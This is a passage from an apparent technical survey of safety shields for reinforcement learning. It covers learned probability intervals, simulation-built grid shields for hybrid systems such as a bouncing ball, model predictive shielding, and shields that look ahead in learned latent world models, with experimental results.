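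LUI can correct a bad start because it gives the old interval less weight when new data conflict with it. Suppose the interval for the probability of a slip is 0 to 10%, with a weight of 10, and the robot slips on five of its next ten moves. The new interval would be 25–30% at the full weight, but it is 33–37% at the reduced weight of 5, which is closer to the observed rate of 50%. Suilen and colleagues point out that an interval can also widen again when new data contradict it.

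They also describe a small modification of LUI for environments that change. PAC intervals cannot be adapted in this way because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. Brorholt and colleagues' loop gives all counts full weight, so after a frost the old data from the dry floor would still lower the estimates.

### Reading an interval

The shield must still choose which probability in the interval to use. A robust shield assumes the worst distribution that the intervals allow, as in the interval MDPs of the previous section, while an optimistic shield assumes the best. After 20 trials in the table, a robust LUI shield uses a slip risk of 40% and an optimistic one uses 7%.

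The difference is largest for actions without data, where the worst case is near-certain disaster and the best case is almost no risk. An optimistic shield thus starts by allowing almost everything and then blocks actions that turn out badly, much like the dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues with its safe sink state. Suilen and colleagues explore optimistically to collect informative data, but compute the final policy from the worst case. They can do this because they assume they may sample freely from the environment, and they do not try to prevent accidents while sampling.

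### A cautious shield blocks its own evidence

A learning agent must balance exploration (trying new actions to gain information) against exploitation (using the best-known actions), which Könighofer and colleagues call a core concept of reinforcement learning. A robust shield upsets this balance because it blocks actions it has too little data about as well as actions known to be dangerous. If the agent never tries an action with too little data, the interval stays wide and the shield keeps blocking the action, even if it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues found that a loop that explored only within the shield could fail in practice for this reason.

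For example, suppose a move off a certain ice tile has a 1% risk of slipping, and the limit is 5%. The robust LUI shield needs about 240 trials of the move before its upper bound on the risk falls below the limit, and the robust PAC shield with 1,000 unknown transitions needs about 3,100. A shield that never makes exceptions would allow no more of these trials once another action met the limit.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the random 5% of steps ignore the shield, so in those steps the agent picks from all actions, including blocked ones. With four possible moves, it tries each blocked move in about 1.25% of its visits to a tile. The 240 trials for LUI then take about 19,000 visits and the 3,100 for PAC about 250,000. This is a slow way to reopen a wrongly blocked action, but it guarantees a steady supply of data. Suilen and colleagues state that all three estimators converge to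 the true probabilities if the agent takes every transition infinitely often. A fixed share of unrestricted random steps can meet this condition for every state the agent keeps reaching, while shielded training in the methods that learn an automaton does not meet it.

As a result, the agent will sometimes do what the shield was built to prevent. In a 100-step episode, it takes five unshielded steps on average, and 99% of these episodes contain at least one. If the agent walks along the edge of the lava for 20 steps and one of its four moves leads into the lava, the agent has a 22% chance of falling in, even if the shield blocks that move on every shielded step.

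Brorholt and colleagues want a final policy that meets the safety limit, a high reward and few accidents during training, but they acknowledge that the third goal conflicts with the other two. Lowering the share of random steps would reduce accidents but also slow the discovery of safe actions. They suggest steering the random steps towards actions that have been tried only a few times, which would give more information for the same number of risks.

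### What is left of the guarantee

If the agent takes random steps that ignore the shield, the shield alone cannot guarantee safety during training, even with PAC intervals that are all correct. The theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues applies during training only because their agent follows the shield at every step.

A guarantee for the final policy would be easier to obtain, but three gaps remain. First, the default estimator, LUI, has no guarantee for finite data. Second, the 5% limit, like that of the offline shield, does not cover a whole run and does not hold when the fallback rule applies. Third, Brorholt and colleagues split the permitted error of 10% among the transitions but not among the successive updates. Each PAC model may be correct with 90% confidence, but a run of 10,000 episodes uses nine models with data, so their permitted errors can add up to 90%. Ashok and colleagues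 avoid this by giving each new computation a smaller part of the total error.

Hoeffding's inequality in its plain form assumes that the number of trials does not depend on their results. A learning agent violates this assumption because the outcomes of an action influence how often the agent repeats it. If early outcomes are unlucky, the action looks worse than it is and the agent avoids it, so the error tends to persist, whereas lucky early outcomes lead to more trials, which correct the error.

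Each of these gaps can be avoided. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) argues that methods which learn the model during training can be combined with its own shields to give provable safety, if formal guarantees on the model's accuracy are available. PAC intervals with the error spread over all updates could supply these guarantees, but they would need the large sample sizes that led Brorholt and colleagues to prefer LUI. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* keeps an end-to-end probabilistic guarantee while the shield adapts, but it needs experts to design the shield in a special language and prove it safe with a theorem prover, whereas the method of Brorholt and colleagues needs only a graph from the engineer.

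### Five environments

They tested 21 configurations of the method, varying settings such as the estimator, the horizon and the time between updates, and repeated each run 100 times. They compared these configurations with an unshielded agent and with an agent whose shield had the true probabilities. All agents, including the unshielded one, received a penalty for accidents. The table shows the final policies under the default configuration, robust LUI. Rewards are averages over 1,000 test episodes. The shares of unsafe episodes are exact probabilities that a model checker computed from the true model.

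| Environment | States | Source of danger | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Another plane crosses and changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | An ant slips towards a predator, more often when close to it | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | The agent slips in random directions near holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | One of two roads pays more but carries a risk at every step | 5.12 | 0.0% |
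| Gravity | 2,000 | A well drags the agent in, more often when close to it | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In most environments, agents with a learned shield had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield had the true model. This is a good result for a shield that starts with no probabilities, but the environments are small, and Brorholt and colleagues designed four of the five for this study.

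The agents without a shield did worst on crossroads and gravity. At the crossroads, the unshielded agent took the risky road because its frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. It earned 9.57 and ended 40.1% of its episodes in an accident. The agent with the learned shield chose the safe road.

In the gravity environment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near the well, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. Here the cost of caution is easy to see:

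| Shield in the gravity environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, robust LUI | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned, robust PAC | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The LUI shield led to almost the same risk as the shield with the true model, but its agent received less than half the reward. The agent with the PAC shield was entirely safe but achieved nothing, because the shield's intervals were still too wide to establish that any worthwhile route was within the limit. In the antlion environment, however, the PAC shield led to a higher reward (6.33) and fewer unsafe episodes (2.8%) than the LUI shield.

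The shield with the point estimate performed poorly. A map of visited states in the antlion environment shows that its agent hardly left the area around the start in 10,000 episodes. The imaginary observations are a likely reason. If they give all outcomes of an untried action equal weight, a slip towards the predator starts with the same estimated probability as a normal step, and this shield has no margin or optimistic reading to offset that.

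### The aircraft exception

In the aircraft environment, the learned shield was riskier than the one with the true model, and its agent earned slightly more reward. Both robust estimators gave cautious estimates, but the resulting policies still ended with more than 8% unsafe episodes, above the 5% limit.

Brorholt and colleagues explain this by how often the agent visits different states. Suppose one manoeuvre has a true risk of 8% and the agent has tried it 1,000 times, while a second has a true risk of 2% and the agent has tried it 20 times without an accident. The robust LUI shield estimates the risk at 8.9% for the first and 33% for the second. Both exceed the limit, so the fallback rule allows only the first, and the agent can try the second only in its rare random steps. It would take about 130 trials for the second to look safer. An optimistic shield would let the agent try the second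 right away. Optimistic shields did lead the agents to explore more here.

The fallback rule applied most of the time in this environment. The other plane moves at random, and learning its behaviour takes more data than learning where a fixed obstacle is. In the other four environments, most shields, though not the robust PAC shield, usually found actions within the limit after only one or two updates.

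A worst-case estimate makes a shield safer only as long as the shield can apply an absolute limit. When the shield has to choose the least bad action, it compares upper bounds on the danger. These bounds also depend on the number of trials, so the shield favours actions that have been tried more often.

### Updates and horizons

The first update, after 1,000 episodes, changed the model more than any later one. The reward then fell in the antlion, sinkholes and gravity environments. Until then the shield had mostly used its fallback rule, and the agent's table favored some actions that the new shield no longer permitted. The update in effect changed the agent's environment, and the reward recovered as the agent adapted.

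More frequent updates were often worse, even though they use the data sooner. Brorholt and colleagues tried intervals from 250 to 2,000 episodes:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: reward / unsafe | Antlion: reward / unsafe | Gravity: reward / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94 / 12.9% | −10.74 / 9.7% | −2.32 / 0.0% |
| 500 | 14.99 / 10.5% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 2.95 / 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 14.89 / 8.3% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
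| 2,000 | 14.72 / 7.0% | 6.06 / 4.0% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

An early update is based on little data, and the resulting shield limits which data the agent collects next. That would explain why the agents with frequent updates missed the good routes in the antlion environment and stayed with a bad one in the aircraft environment. But in the sinkholes environment, the reward was highest (84.78) with updates every 500 episodes and only 57.05 with updates every 1,000. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best everywhere. A designer would have to find the right one by trial, and on a real system each trial is a complete training run, with the accidents that happen during it.

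Comparing the two kinds of exploration supports the decision to let random steps ignore the shield. When the agent could explore only among allowed actions, it stopped looking for alternatives once the shield had found one admissible route. This made no significant difference to the reward where that first route was good enough, but it kept the agent from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity environments.

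The horizon also had a large effect. At the crossroads, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes ended in an accident, the same as without a shield. With horizons of 100 steps or more, the figure was 0.0%. In the gravity environment, agents with a horizon of six steps earned a reward of 24.61, and 47.1% of their episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 200 steps, the reward was 1.24 and 1.5% of episodes were unsafe. The right horizon depends on how long a danger can take to appear, and a designer who doesn't know the probabilities may not know that.

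## Shields built by simulation for hybrid systems

The adaptive shield of the previous section counts transitions between at most 2,000 states. A ball's height and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot count transitions between them one by one. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, divide such values into ranges and find the transitions between them by simulation. They assume that a simulator is available that can start from any state, and they compute the shield before the agent starts to learn.

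### A bouncing ball

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. The team's main example is a bouncing ball. In the air, the ball's height changes smoothly with its velocity, and gravity lowers the velocity by 9.81 m/s every second. Each bounce is a jump, because the velocity reverses instantly and the ball keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed.

Every 0.1 seconds, a player chooses whether to hit the ball. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. It sends a slowly falling ball down at 4 m/s and a rising ball down faster. The ball is dead when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less, and the safety specification requires that the ball never goes dead. The player loses one point per hit, so they should hit as rarely as possible.

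Reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1,000 points for a dead ball produced a player that hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes but could still let it die.

### Turning the ball into a game

The program builds the shield in four steps:

1. It divides the heights and velocities into a grid of equal cells.
2. In each cell it places n evenly spaced sample points per dimension, which makes n² points for the ball.
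3. From every point it simulates each action for 0.1 seconds and records the cell where the ball ends up.
4. It solves the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues on the cells, in which the environment may answer an action with any recorded cell. A cell that contains a dead state counts as unsafe.

In a coarse grid with cells 1 metre high and 1 m/s wide, one cell covers heights of 5 to 6 metres and upward speeds of 2 to 3 m/s. With n = 2, the sample points are its four corners. If the player doesn't hit, a ball that starts at 5 metres and 2 m/s is at 5.15 metres and 1.02 m/s after 0.1 seconds, so it has left the cell. A ball that starts at 5 metres and just under 3 m/s is at 5.25 metres and 2.02 m/s, so it is still in the cell. The ball can therefore stay in this cell forever in the game, although gravity makes this impossible in reality.

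The game contains such impossible moves because it does not record where in a cell the ball was. The adversary can use them to take energy from the ball at every step. On a coarse grid, this can make every cell unsafe, and then no shield exists. Smaller cells limit the adversary more but require more computation. Halving the side of a cell quadruples the number of cells for the ball and multiplies it by eight for a system with three variables.

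### Missed jumps

Too few sample points cause the opposite error: the program misses possible moves. Suppose a robot always hops 50 cm, and one of its cells is 10 cm long. A drain lies 54 to 56 cm from the cell's left edge, so the robot lands in the drain if it starts between 4 and 6 cm into the cell. With n = 4, the sample points are at 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 cm. No hop from these points ends in the drain, so the shield allows the hop from the whole cell.

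The shield is then unsound, so an action it allows can violate the specification even if the simulator is perfect. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the cells is also a shield for the real system if the transitions between cells are complete. Sampling can only find some of these transitions, so the proof does not apply to the shields they build. More points usually help, but in the drain example, three points (at 0, 5 and 10 cm) would have found the danger that four points miss.

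Randomness makes it easier for the simulation to miss a possible move, because one starting point can have many outcomes. The 2023 method samples each random quantity evenly, as an extra dimension, or uses its worst value where the engineer knows it. For a bounce, the worst value is the largest loss of speed.

The method also checks the specification only when the agent chooses an action. This is enough to detect a ball that has stopped bouncing and stays that way, but it misses a collision if two cars touch and separate between decisions.

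To measure how many transitions the program misses, the team simulated one step from each of 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the program had recorded the resulting transition. With three sample points per dimension and cells of side 1 or less, it had recorded over 99% of them. A two-minute run has 1,200 decisions, so an error rate of 1% would still mean about 12 unrecorded transitions per run. Most of these do no harm, because the ball usually lands in a cell that is also safe, and when it doesn't, the program often detects the danger from a neighbouring sample point.

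### The cost of certainty

Reachability analysis is the rigorous alternative to simulating single points. It computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach from a cell. For systems whose equations include functions such as sine, no algorithm can compute the exact set in every case, so tools compute a larger one. This set still includes every reachable state, so the resulting shield is safe by construction as long as the equations are right.

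The team compared their method with JuliaReach, a reachability tool, on the same grid of 3.6 million cells. With four sample points per dimension, running the simulations and solving the game took 19 minutes. JuliaReach took 41 hours, about 130 times as long, because it had to split each 0.1-second period into 100 small time steps. With 50 larger steps it still took more than 24 hours, and the reachable sets it computed were so large that the starting state counted as unsafe. On a coarser grid of 900,000 cells, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy exists, while the sampling method produced a shield that passed all later tests.

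The two shields for the finer grid largely agree, but the rigorous one is slightly stricter. The ball is also an easy case for reachability analysis because its motion between bounces follows linear equations. The team did not try the rigorous method on the systems below.

### Testing the finished shield

The construction gives no guarantee, so the team tests the shield with further simulation, running the shielded system many times and counting the violations. This is statistical model checking, which Ashok and colleagues also use. UPPAAL, a widely used verification tool, includes a statistical model checker that accepts arbitrary equations of motion and floating-point arithmetic because it only simulates.

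A test without violations still leaves room for some risk. The Clopper–Pearson bound for an outcome that never occurred applies here too. With the whole permitted error of 5% on the upper side, the risk per run after n clean runs is at most

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A thousand clean runs therefore show that the risk is below about 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

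| Clean runs | Upper bound on the risk per run, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The bound holds only for the tested policy, because each policy visits different cells. If the hopping robot's first policy never enters the cell in front of the drain, it could pass a million runs, while a second policy under the same shield could land in the drain. Further training also changes the policy, so the bound no longer applies. The bound also depends on the starting states and the length of the runs. It describes the simulator, so it covers the real robot only to the extent that the two agree.

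Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield with an agent that picks its actions at random, since a trained agent may have learned to avoid danger and would then rarely test the shield. This is sensible, but random actions also leave some behavior mostly untested. An agent that tries to use few hits has a reason to wait until the last moment the shield allows, and a random agent seldom does this many times in a row.

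### Four systems

The team ran the random agent for a million episodes under each shield. Besides the ball, they tested three systems:

- In cruise control, a car has to follow another car as closely as possible without a crash.
- A DC-DC boost converter, an industrial circuit, has to turn 10 volts into 15, within half a volt.
- An industrial oil pump has to keep the volume in a tank within limits while consumption follows a 20-second cycle with random variation.

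"No shield" in the table means that the game had no safe strategy from the starting state.

| System | Cells | Points per dimension | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 900,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Ball | 900,000 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| Ball | 3.6 million | 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| Cruise control | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | No shield |
| Cruise control | 1.5 million | Several settings | 13–36 min | No unsafe run |
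| Boost converter | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | No unsafe run |
| Boost converter | 310,000 | 3 or 4 | 2–4 min | No shield |
| Boost converter | 7 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | No unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | No shield |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min | No unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | No unsafe run |

The first row shows that a missed transition can cause accidents. Using four points per dimension instead of two eliminated the problem and added 24 seconds of computing time.

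For the boost converter, the coarse grid with two points gave a shield that passed a million test runs. With three points, the program found more transitions, and the game on the same grid no longer had a safe strategy. The first shield therefore existed only because the program had missed transitions. It may still be safe in practice, because the extra transitions may lead to danger only through moves that the coarse grid adds and the real system cannot make. In that case the two errors roughly cancel out, but the test does not show how reliably they do so.

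For these three systems, the team reports at least a 99.9995% probability of safety at 99% confidence, which a million runs without a safety violation would be enough to establish. For the ball, they report 99.9999%, which would take about five million such runs.

### Shielding during training or afterwards

Brorholt and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for restricting the agent from the first training episode and "post-shielding" for adding a shield to an agent that has already learned without one. These terms describe when the shield is applied relative to training, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish masking unsafe actions from overwriting them.

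They compared both with unshielded agents that received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation, and repeated every training run ten times. Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but violated the specification. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not reliably prevent them.

Agents trained under the shield had lower costs than agents that received it after training. In cruise control, an agent trained under the shield had a cost of 6,912, which was 39% less than the 11,371 for an agent shielded afterwards. The agent trained without the shield had learned a plan that relied on forbidden actions, and the shield interrupted it about 13.5 times per run. The agent trained under the shield had learned the best plan among the allowed actions.

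When a shield added after training interrupts the agent, it often has several safe actions to choose from, and the baseline picks one at random. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost instead cut the cost by only 5% and raised the number of interruptions by 29%. Choosing actions to make interruptions less frequent reduced them by 15% but raised the cost by 4%. Neither method performed nearly as well as training the agent under the shield.

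The comparison covers only the final controller. The agents trained in a simulator, so those that trained without a shield did no damage. On a real machine, pre-shielding would also guard against accidents during training.

### Better coordinates

The grid must be fine because its lines run across the natural motion of the system. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the state with different variables instead of shrinking the cells.

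For the ball, they replace height with mechanical energy, which is g · height + ½ · velocity² for a mass of 1 kg, where g is 9.81. This energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so in a grid of energy and velocity the ball stays in the same row until it bounces or is hit. The adversary can therefore no longer drain its energy in mid-air. To simulate a step, the program converts each sample point to height and velocity, applies the original equations and converts the result back.

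| System | New variables | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle, and angular speed relative to a fitted curve | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The speed-up for the ball is probably smaller than a thousandfold. The 19 minutes match the 2023 run with 3.6 million cells, but the 2023 grid with 900,000 cells took just over two minutes. Computing with the new variables is about a hundred times faster than that.

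The new variables must keep all the information relevant to safety. Energy and height did not work for the ball because they do not show whether it is rising or falling, and every cell was classed as unsafe. The team proves that a shield in the new variables is valid in the original ones, but the proof again requires the set of transitions between cells to be complete.

For the ball and the satellite, they chose the variables from knowledge of physics. They know of no similar conserved quantity for the pole, so they first solved the game for only three steps on a coarse grid. This gave a rough outline of the dangerous region, and they fitted a curve to its middle. Measured from this curve, the boundaries between safe and unsafe states are nearly straight. It is not known whether this procedure works for other systems.

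The coarser grids did not make the agents worse. In the satellite task, where an agent has to visit as many target areas as possible, the average score was 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the new one. The original grid marked a large region around the central obstacle as unsafe even though the satellite could fly there safely, which probably explains part of the original shield's low score.

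### Uppaal Coshy

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the method into UPPAAL, so an engineer can write a model, compute a shield, train an agent under it and test the result in one program. Automating the method required several choices that affect safety.

The earlier version needed an engineer to find each source of randomness in a model and sample it evenly. Coshy cannot detect these sources automatically, so it lets the simulator draw the random values and repeats each simulation m times. This can miss rare outcomes. With three points in each of two dimensions and m = 20, Coshy runs 180 simulations per cell and action, and has about a 16% chance of missing an outcome that occurs with probability 1% in each simulation.

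The grid also covers only a limited range of speeds, and a ball can move faster than that. By default, Coshy stops with an error when a simulation leaves the grid, but the user can instead count everything outside as safe or as unsafe. Counting it as safe has the same weakness as the safe sink state of Waga and colleagues, because the shield is built without information about what happens there. If it is counted as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast.

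The user can keep the grid small by leaving out variables such as the accumulated cost. The simulator still needs values for these variables, so Coshy takes them from the model's initial state. If an omitted variable matters for safety, the shield can be unsound. For example, if the oil pump's grid omitted the position in the 20-second consumption cycle, the shield would be based only on the start of the cycle.

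A grid with over a million cells takes too much memory for many small control computers, but the shield usually allows the same actions in neighbouring cells. The CAAP algorithm merges cells with the same allowed actions into larger rectangles and stores these as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "is the velocity below 3?". The shield makes exactly the same decisions as before.

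| System | Repeats m | Time to build | Cells | Rectangles after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Boost converter | 20 | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk against the clock | 20 | 82 s | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 1 | 0.1 s | 168 | 24 |

With energy instead of height, the ball needed only 1,300 cells, which CAAP reduced to 79 rectangles, and the computation took five seconds.

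An agent trained only to minimize hits never hit the ball, which stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the agent used about 35 hits in two minutes and the ball kept bouncing in all 10,000 runs. The other shields in the table also had no failures in 10,000 runs. At 99% confidence, this means the risk of failure is at most 0.053% per run, a bound about a hundred times weaker than that from the million-run tests of 2023.

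### Simulating at run time

All these shields cover every grid cell in advance, so the computation multiplies with each additional variable. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, avoid the grid by simulating only from the current state, when the agent is about to act.

The shield relies on a backup policy, a simple controller that only has to keep the system safe. For a pole on a cart, the backup stops the cart and holds the pole upright. The invariant set is a region around this resting position that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. Before each step, the shield simulates the agent's action followed by up to N steps of the backup. If the simulated system reaches the invariant set without an accident, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. It can always keep the system safe from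 there because the check at the previous step showed that it would succeed.

The original version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), assumed a system without randomness, for which a single simulation is enough. With random disturbances, the shield runs K simulations and lets the agent act only if all of them succeed. If the chance of a failure is at least ε, all K succeed with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^K. To keep this below δ, the shield needs

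K = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), rounded up.

This is the 3/n rule solved for n. For ε = δ = 5%, the formula gives 59 simulations, close to 3/0.05 = 60, and for ε = δ = 1% it gives 459.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the total risk of a run stays below ε if the shield requires more certainty at each step than at the one before. The number of simulations needed then grows rapidly, and with ε = δ = 5%, step 200 alone would need about 19 million. They expect practical versions to use the same ε at every step, which limits the risk of each step but not of the whole run.

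The simulations run at every step, while the system waits for a decision. In the cart-pole task, a shield with ε = δ = 10% took 0.15 seconds per action, and one with ε = δ = 1% took 3 seconds. Both are too slow for the cart-pole controller in the state-space study, which acts every 0.02 seconds. An earlier version for random systems took 12 seconds and 33 minutes per action at the same two settings. It estimated the whole set of reachable states instead of only checking whether each simulation succeeds. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) acknowledges that the two shortcuts used to speed up this version break its guarantee.

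Bastani and colleagues tested their shield on simulated systems, including the cart-pole and a bicycle that has to pass two obstacles. They also made the tasks harder after training, for example with larger obstacles or added noise. The unshielded policies did very badly on the harder versions, while the shielded ones stayed safe in all 100 runs. By the 3/n rule, 100 safe runs are compatible with a risk of up to 3%. The theorem assumes bounded disturbances, so it does not cover the tests with added noise, which was Gaussian and therefore unbounded.

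Staying safe sometimes interfered with the task. In about half of the runs on the original bicycle task, the backup stopped the bicycle and it made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way. On the harder version, the shield used the backup almost all the time.

| | Grid shield | Statistical model predictive shield |
|---|---|---|
| When it simulates | Before training, from every cell | Before every action, from the current state |
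| What the engineer supplies | A simulator and a bounded grid | A simulator, a backup policy and its invariant set |
| Main limit | The number of variables | The time available per action |
| What it can miss | A jump between sample points | A rare disturbance that none of the K simulations contains |
| Formal guarantee | None, only a test afterwards | A limit on the risk, per step in practice |

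Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, keep the backup policy but replace the simulations with a formula. They use the agent's own data to learn the system's behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. The program computes how this uncertainty grows over the N steps of the backup and checks whether the resulting region stays safe. A stricter safety level only enlarges the region, so it takes no extra computing time.

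The engineer still has to supply a linear backup controller and its invariant set. The formula is also approximate, because after each step the program replaces the true distribution of states with a normal distribution that has the same mean and spread. This may be inaccurate for rare accidents, which depend on the tails of the distribution.

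## Shields that look ahead in a learned latent world model

Gaussian processes work for systems with a few measured variables, but they work poorly with camera images. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and the designers may not know which matter for safety. A latent world model is a neural network that compresses each image into an internal (latent) state and predicts how this state changes. A shield can simulate the agent's next steps inside the network. The designers need a signal that shows, after each real step, whether the agent has violated the safety specification, but they don't have to supply states, a transition graph or a simulator.

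### Learning from images

The shields below use the world model of Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The model's latent state has two parts. The memory, h, summarises the past, and a network computes it from the previous latent state and the last action. The random part, z, represents what the memory cannot determine, such as whether a robot has just slipped.

For every recorded step, an encoder computes a probability distribution for z from the memory and the new image, and a transition predictor computes another from the memory alone. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ, so the predictor learns to predict what the encoder would infer from the image. Other networks learn to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state, so the state has to retain the information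 they need.

To look ahead, the program starts from the latent state for the current image. It then repeatedly picks an action, updates the memory and draws z from the transition predictor, without using any new images. If the model is accurate, a simulated robot that leaves an ice tile slides into the lava about 10% of the time. Dreamer also trains its policy on these simulated sequences, so it needs less real experience.

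### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) added a network that predicts whether a latent state violates the specification. Before each action, the shield simulates up to 20 futures. Each starts with the proposed action and then follows the agent's policy with a little random noise. If the share of futures with a violation exceeds a limit, the shield tries the other actions until it finds one with a safe future. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action.

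An earlier method, bounded prescience shielding, searches all possible action sequences in the game's program. Latent shielding saves computation by simulating only what the agent is likely to do. But unlike the safety value, its estimate depends on the agent's policy, so a harmless action can look dangerous if the agent is likely to act recklessly afterwards.

Sampling 20 futures also gives only a rough estimate of an action's risk. In the team's grid world, the limit on that estimate fell from 50% to 12.5% during training. At 12.5%, the shield allows up to two unsafe futures in 20, so an action with a 20% risk in the model still passes about 21% of the time.

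If the untrained model labels every state unsafe, the shield prevents the exploration that would correct the model. He et al. therefore introduce the shield gradually. In the grid world, the shield was off for the first ten episodes, then on in every third episode, later in every second, and permanently after 30 episodes. In the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start.

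They tested the shield in the grid world and on a road that ends at a cliff, where the car's controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. The table shows averages over five training runs. The "simulator shield" in the table is bounded prescience shielding.

| Environment | Training violations: none / latent / simulator shield | Violations per test episode: none / latent / simulator | Test reward: none / latent / simulator |
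|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed map | 2,306 / 1,262 / 0 | 2.25 / 0.30 / 0 | 13,148 / 15,067 / 12,468 |
| Grid world, generated maps | 15,309 / 14,018 / 0 | 33.7 / 4.5 / 0 | 6,825 / 8,084 / 1,938 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 / 58 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10.8 / 8.6 / 10.5 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 / 92 / 80 | 0.54 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 6.6 / 8.1 / 7.1 |

In both grid worlds, the latent shield cut test violations by a factor of about 7.5. On the generated maps, it reduced training violations by only 8%, far less than the variation between runs. On the cliff with controls that rarely stick, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent had any test violations, and the shielded agent earned somewhat less.

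He and colleagues also compared the models' predictions from the same start and ten actions. The model trained under the latent shield gave the most accurate images. The agent with the simulator shield had never entered an unsafe tile, and they suggest that its model therefore had difficulty representing one. A latent shield thus depends on past violations. They call these violations a necessary sacrifice unless the model can be trained beforehand, and acknowledge that the shield has no formal guarantee for the real environment.

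### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the search for another action with a second policy in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023). They developed the idea into a general method, AMBS, in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The task policy learns to maximise reward. The safe policy ignores reward and learns to minimise a cost, which is zero in safe states and a fixed number C in unsafe ones. Both policies learn from simulated sequences.

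For every real step, the shield does the following:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program simulates 512 futures that begin with this action, with the task policy making all later choices.
3. It counts the futures without a violation.
4. If their share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses.

Here Δ is the accepted risk over the horizon and ε is an allowance for errors in the estimate. In the experiments, Δ was 10% and ε was nine percentage points, so at least 99% of the futures had to be safe, meaning at most five of the 512 could be unsafe. An action with a 1% risk in the model fails this test about 40% of the time, so the shield is much stricter than its nominal 10% limit.

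Unlike the shield of Bastani and colleagues, AMBS never simulates its backup, the safe policy. That policy takes over when the task policy looks dangerous, whether or not it can do better. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, state that the agent is then safe only if the safe policy's training has converged. Early in training, the safe policy has not yet converged.

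### Extending the horizon with a safety critic

AMBS simulates only 15 steps because the model's errors accumulate from step to step. It looks further ahead with a safety critic, a network that estimates the total future cost if the task policy continues from a given latent state.

In one illustration, a robot is near a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. If the shield looks only two steps ahead, the belt seems harmless, and by the time the acid is within those two steps, the robot can no longer get off. The critic learns from simulated experience that the belt leads to a safety violation, so the shield can keep the robot off it without simulating further ahead.

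The program adds the critic's estimate for the last simulated state to the cost of the simulated steps. It counts the future as safe if the total is below

γ^(T−1) · C,

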